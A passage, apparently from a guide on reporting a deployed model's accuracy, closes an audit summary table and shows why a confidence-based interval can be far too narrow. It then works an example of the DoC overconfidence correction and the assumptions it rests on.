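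| Not estimated | Accuracy within each category, because there were too few labels |
| Changes since the previous report | No new model version, no change to the calibration map, no alarms |
| Next audit | January, or after any change to the model |

If the operator had reported only the confidence-based estimate, its Poisson binomial interval would have been 0.896 to 0.904. This interval is much narrower than the audited one, but the true accuracy lies more than five points outside it.

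Suppose average confidence falls to 0.88 in December and the operator has no new labels. Subtracting the same 0.06, as DoC does, gives an estimate of 0.82. Next to this estimate, the report should state the assumption that overconfidence has not changed and the date of the audit used for the correction. The old margin of 4.2 points covers the sampling error in the November audit but not any change in overconfidence since then.
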